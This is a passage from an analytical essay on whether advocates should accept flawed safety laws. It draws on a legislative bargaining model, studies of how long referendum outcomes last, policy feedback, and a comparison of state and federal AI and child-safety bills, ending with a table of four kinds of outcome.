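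A more basic limit is that advocates may not value outcomes on the same scale. A removal rule may help a woman whose former partner has published her pictures and hurt a sex worker whose lawful posts disappear. Groups that represent the two women can agree on every probability in the formula and still disagree about whether b is positive or negative.

### How today's law changes later votes

In the illustration, p and q are fixed, but in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, today's vote changes what a later legislature will accept. A proposer, such as a majority leader or a president, offers a bill to the legislator with the deciding vote. If the legislator accepts, the bill becomes law until another bill replaces it. An election may then change the proposer, the deciding legislator or both, and the process repeats.

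Suppose protection is measured from 0 to 10 and current law is at 2. The deciding legislator prefers 4 and will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 4 as current law is. A proposer who wants as much protection as possible gets 6. After an election, the new deciding legislator prefers 6, so the law stays there. If the proposer had waited, the law would still be at 2, and the new legislator would have accepted anything up to 10.

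Waiting can also limit the damage from a bad election. Suppose the new proposer wants as little protection as possible and the new deciding legislator wants a level of 2. If the law is still at 2, the legislator will reject any change. If it has moved to 6, she will accept even 0, because 0 is closer to 2 than 6 is. An ambitious reform can therefore leave people with less protection than they had before.

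If the later proposer and the later deciding legislator want to move the law in opposite directions, nothing passes, and whatever advocates won earlier stays in place. In this model, advocates should therefore accept a partial reform when they expect gridlock. They have a reason to decline it when they expect allies to hold both positions, or opponents to hold both. In either case the reason is not conclusive, because they would also go without the partial reform in the meantime.

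The model is theoretical, and its main version assumes that the deciding legislator ignores how her vote affects later ones. It also places bills on a single scale, while real bills differ in several ways at once. But it explains some behavior that otherwise looks odd. In 1969, left-wing members of Britain's Labour Party, led by Michael Foot, helped defeat their own government's plan to limit the voting rights of hereditary members of the House of Lords. They wanted to abolish the chamber, and Foot feared that reform would give it "greater legitimacy and longevity". Most hereditary members kept their seats for another thirty years, and the House of Lords still exists.

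The reverse tactic is to concede some reform to prevent more. Britain's Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote in 1867, and one historian cited by Buisseret and Bernhardt thought this postponed further change for nearly 20 years. Glantz and colleagues accused tobacco companies of the same tactic. An AI company that endorses a modest bill may be doing this too, or it may just think the bill is reasonable.

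For the next two years, what the model recommends on AI depends heavily on President Trump. Democrats will control what Congress proposes, but he can veto it, as Revell (2026) noted in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. If Trump wants weaker rules than the country has now, the result is probably gridlock, and advocates who turned down a partial law in 2026 may have to wait until 2029. If he has come to want somewhat stronger rules, he and the Democrats have something to agree on. Hashim thinks the scale of the Republicans' defeat could lead Trump to sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, and expects one stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, as Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, they would need four Republicans to end debate on it.

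### Whether weak laws get repaired

Elections and lawmakers' preferences differ from one bill to the next, so it is hard to measure whether passing a flawed law blocks a better one. Close referendums come nearest to a fair test. *How long do policy changes matter*, an author's summary of his own study, covers votes in some US states since 1900 that were decided by no more than 2.5 percentage points. A measure that got 49.5% of the vote had about as much support as one that got 50.5%, so later differences between measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed come mostly from whether they passed.

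Many of the measures that narrowly failed passed within a few years or decades, but after that the gap between them and the measures that had narrowly passed stopped shrinking. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with roughly 40% of those that had narrowly failed.

This study supports accepting the bill on offer, because a policy that fails once may not get another chance, but it also supports the fear of lock-in, because most policies that pass stay in force. The study tracks only whether a policy was in force, so it would count a weak law that legislators had strengthened several times the same as one they had never changed. Measures that half the voters oppose are also a poor guide to child safety bills, which often pass almost unanimously and so probably have a better chance of coming back after a defeat.

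Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied amendment more directly in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*. They found that Congress leaves some major laws as written but strengthens or weakens others soon after passing them. Laws written by diverse coalitions, such as those formed when different parties controlled different parts of the government, were less durable than laws written by a strong, united majority. This suggests that a bargain between the parties, such as the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would be easier to reopen than a law that one party wrote alone. The finding gives some support to advocates who accept a compromise in the hope of improving it later, but companies could reopen the same bargain to weaken it.

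Merrill (2018), in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, describes many of the most important American statutes as practically impossible to amend, and thinks political polarization is making the problem worse. His examples include the Sherman Antitrust Act, the country's basic law against monopolies, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out how federal agencies make rules. Both use broad language that judges can adapt to new circumstances without Congress, but judges can't lower a numerical limit such as the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, even if smaller models become dangerous.

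Merrill's point about polarization applies much more to Congress than to the states. Less than a year after passing SB 243, which two advocacy groups had found too weak to support, California replaced much of it with Adam's Law. No other law in these disputes was fixed as quickly, and the change came while families were suing OpenAI over their children's deaths.

### Who gains from the flaw

A law can also change the politics around it, which political scientists call policy feedback. The law professors Levinson and Sachs argue that officials can entrench a policy without a special rule against amending it, by passing ordinary laws that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. A scholar of reform, discussing the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, similarly told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that laws tend to last when they create groups with a stake in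 keeping them. After the act passed, Congress repealed some of the provisions that its designers had counted on to control costs.

Policy feedback doesn't always protect a law, even one that provides generous benefits. The US government greatly expanded tax credits and health coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard theories predicted that the beneficiaries would defend those programs, but Congress let many of them expire. A law can also undermine itself by imposing burdens that organized groups did not expect.

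A flawed safety law is harder to repair when companies would lose from the repair. If the law overrides state laws or shields companies from liability, they will defend that benefit for as long as it lasts. Congress restricted states' power over cigarette advertising in the 1960s and did not loosen the restriction until 2009. Section 230's liability shield dates from 1996, and Congress first narrowed it with FOSTA in 2018. A weak duty gives companies no new benefit to defend. They will resist a stronger duty, but they resisted the weak one too.

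Some provisions create supporters for stricter rules. An audit requirement creates paid work for auditors, who then have a reason to lobby for wider audits and better enforcement, as DCI Consulting does in New York City. Auditors may also resist reforms that would threaten their fees, such as having an agency assign them to companies at random.

Disasters can also overcome resistance to fixing a weak law. The US food and drug law of 1906 did not require companies to test medicines for safety before selling them. In 1937 a new liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. This history offers little comfort to advocates who mainly fear a single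 AI catastrophe, because Congress strengthened the law only after people had been harmed.

### Whether state laws raise the price of a federal deal

Many AI safety advocates think waiting for Congress does less harm than it seems to, because states keep passing laws in the meantime. In May 2026, when Illinois's House passed its audit law, the newsletter Transformer argued that the companies and investors who had fought federal rules had hurt their own cause. Obernolte was then offering mandatory transparency in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer reasoned that once a state required outside audits, safety advocates would not give up state powers for less, so any federal deal would have to include audits.

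The order of events fits this claim. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium that offered safety advocates nothing in return. The draft of June 2026 combined federal audits with a three-year override, the July bill kept the audits and narrowed the override, and the November summary left stronger state laws in place. Each proposal was better for safety advocates than the one before, and the states had passed more laws in the meantime.

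But the June draft already required outside evaluators when Obernolte and Trahan published it, only days after Transformer described transparency as Obernolte's offer. Drafters rarely write a licensing system for evaluators in a few days, so they had probably settled on audits before the Illinois vote. They could have been watching the Illinois bill advance, but Trahan said she joined the talks because of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. Public worry about AI was also growing. State laws plausibly contributed to the change, but these events can't show how much.

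The mechanism also has limits. CSIS found that the states' strictest proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled companies' existing practice had become law. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York legislators removed one from their state's law after fierce opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law. So far the states have pushed the terms of a deal roughly as far as the leading developers will tolerate. Each new state law also gives the other companies a stronger reason to want a federal override.

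If the claim is even partly right, advocates should treat flawed state bills and flawed federal bills differently. A weak state law leaves 49 other states free to do better, and one of them may do so within a year, as Illinois did. It also gives advocates more to bargain with in Washington. A weak federal law that overrides state laws removes both benefits. Most advocates supported SB 53 and attacked Anthropic's leaked draft, which would have overridden state laws.

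### Four outcomes

The cases fall into four groups, judged by what the opponents had asked for. Several belong in more than one.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Sponsors improved the text | Great American AI Act, whose override became narrower in July 2026; Kids Online Safety Act, which stopped letting state officials enforce the duty of care; California's SB 813, which lost its liability shield; EU child abuse regulation, whose Council text dropped compulsory scanning |
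| The bill became law and events bore out the objection | New York City's hiring law, under which few employers published audits; FOSTA, after which websites closed lawful sections; Australia's age limit, after which more parents were unaware of their children's social media use |
| The bill died and a stronger one followed | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, replaced by Adam's Law within a year; the 1997 tobacco deal, followed by federal regulation in 2009 without limits on lawsuits; Washington Privacy Act, followed by a stronger law on health data only |
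| The bill died and little followed for years | Kids Online Safety Act, still not law after almost five years; tobacco regulation between 1998 and 2009; general privacy rules in Washington State |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not fit any of these groups because nobody publishes the figures needed to tell whether its removal rule hurts people. The British age limit, the KIDS Act and the final version of the FRONTIER Act are too recent to classify.

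Improving a proposal's text did not always lead to a better law. When SB 813 lost its liability shield, companies lost their main reason to seek verification. Privacy groups won the change they had fought for in the EU regulation, but Eurochild regretted it. The Kids Online Safety Act has been improved several times but has never taken effect.

Opponents had little chance to influence bills that passed over their objections, and being right did not help them much afterwards. New York City has not tightened its hiring law in the five years since the council passed it. Judges narrowed FOSTA, but Congress has not revised it. Australia is the hardest case to judge, because the critics were right about parents but so far wrong about widespread loneliness.

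Each of the stronger laws had other causes besides the opposition. Newsom had promised a new chatbot bill before anyone objected to the ballot measure. The health data law followed the end of the constitutional right to abortion, and the tobacco law followed the 2008 election. The opponents contributed mainly by preventing weaker laws that could have blocked stronger ones when the opportunity came. This helped smokers who later sued more than it helped Washington residents, who had no general privacy rights in the meantime.

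Opposition from safety advocates did not clearly kill any of the bills that failed. House Republican leaders never brought the Kids Online Safety Act to a vote in 2024. Cigarette companies turned against the McCain bill and paid to defeat it, though health groups had pushed its terms past what the companies would accept. The Washington Privacy Act is the closest case, because the House and Senate disagreed over the right to sue, the ACLU's main demand.

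Which group a bill belongs to also depends on when someone classifies it. In 2001, when Pertschuk blamed his own movement for the tobacco deal's failure, nothing had replaced the deal. After the 2009 law passed, the failure seemed to have allowed a stronger bill to succeed.
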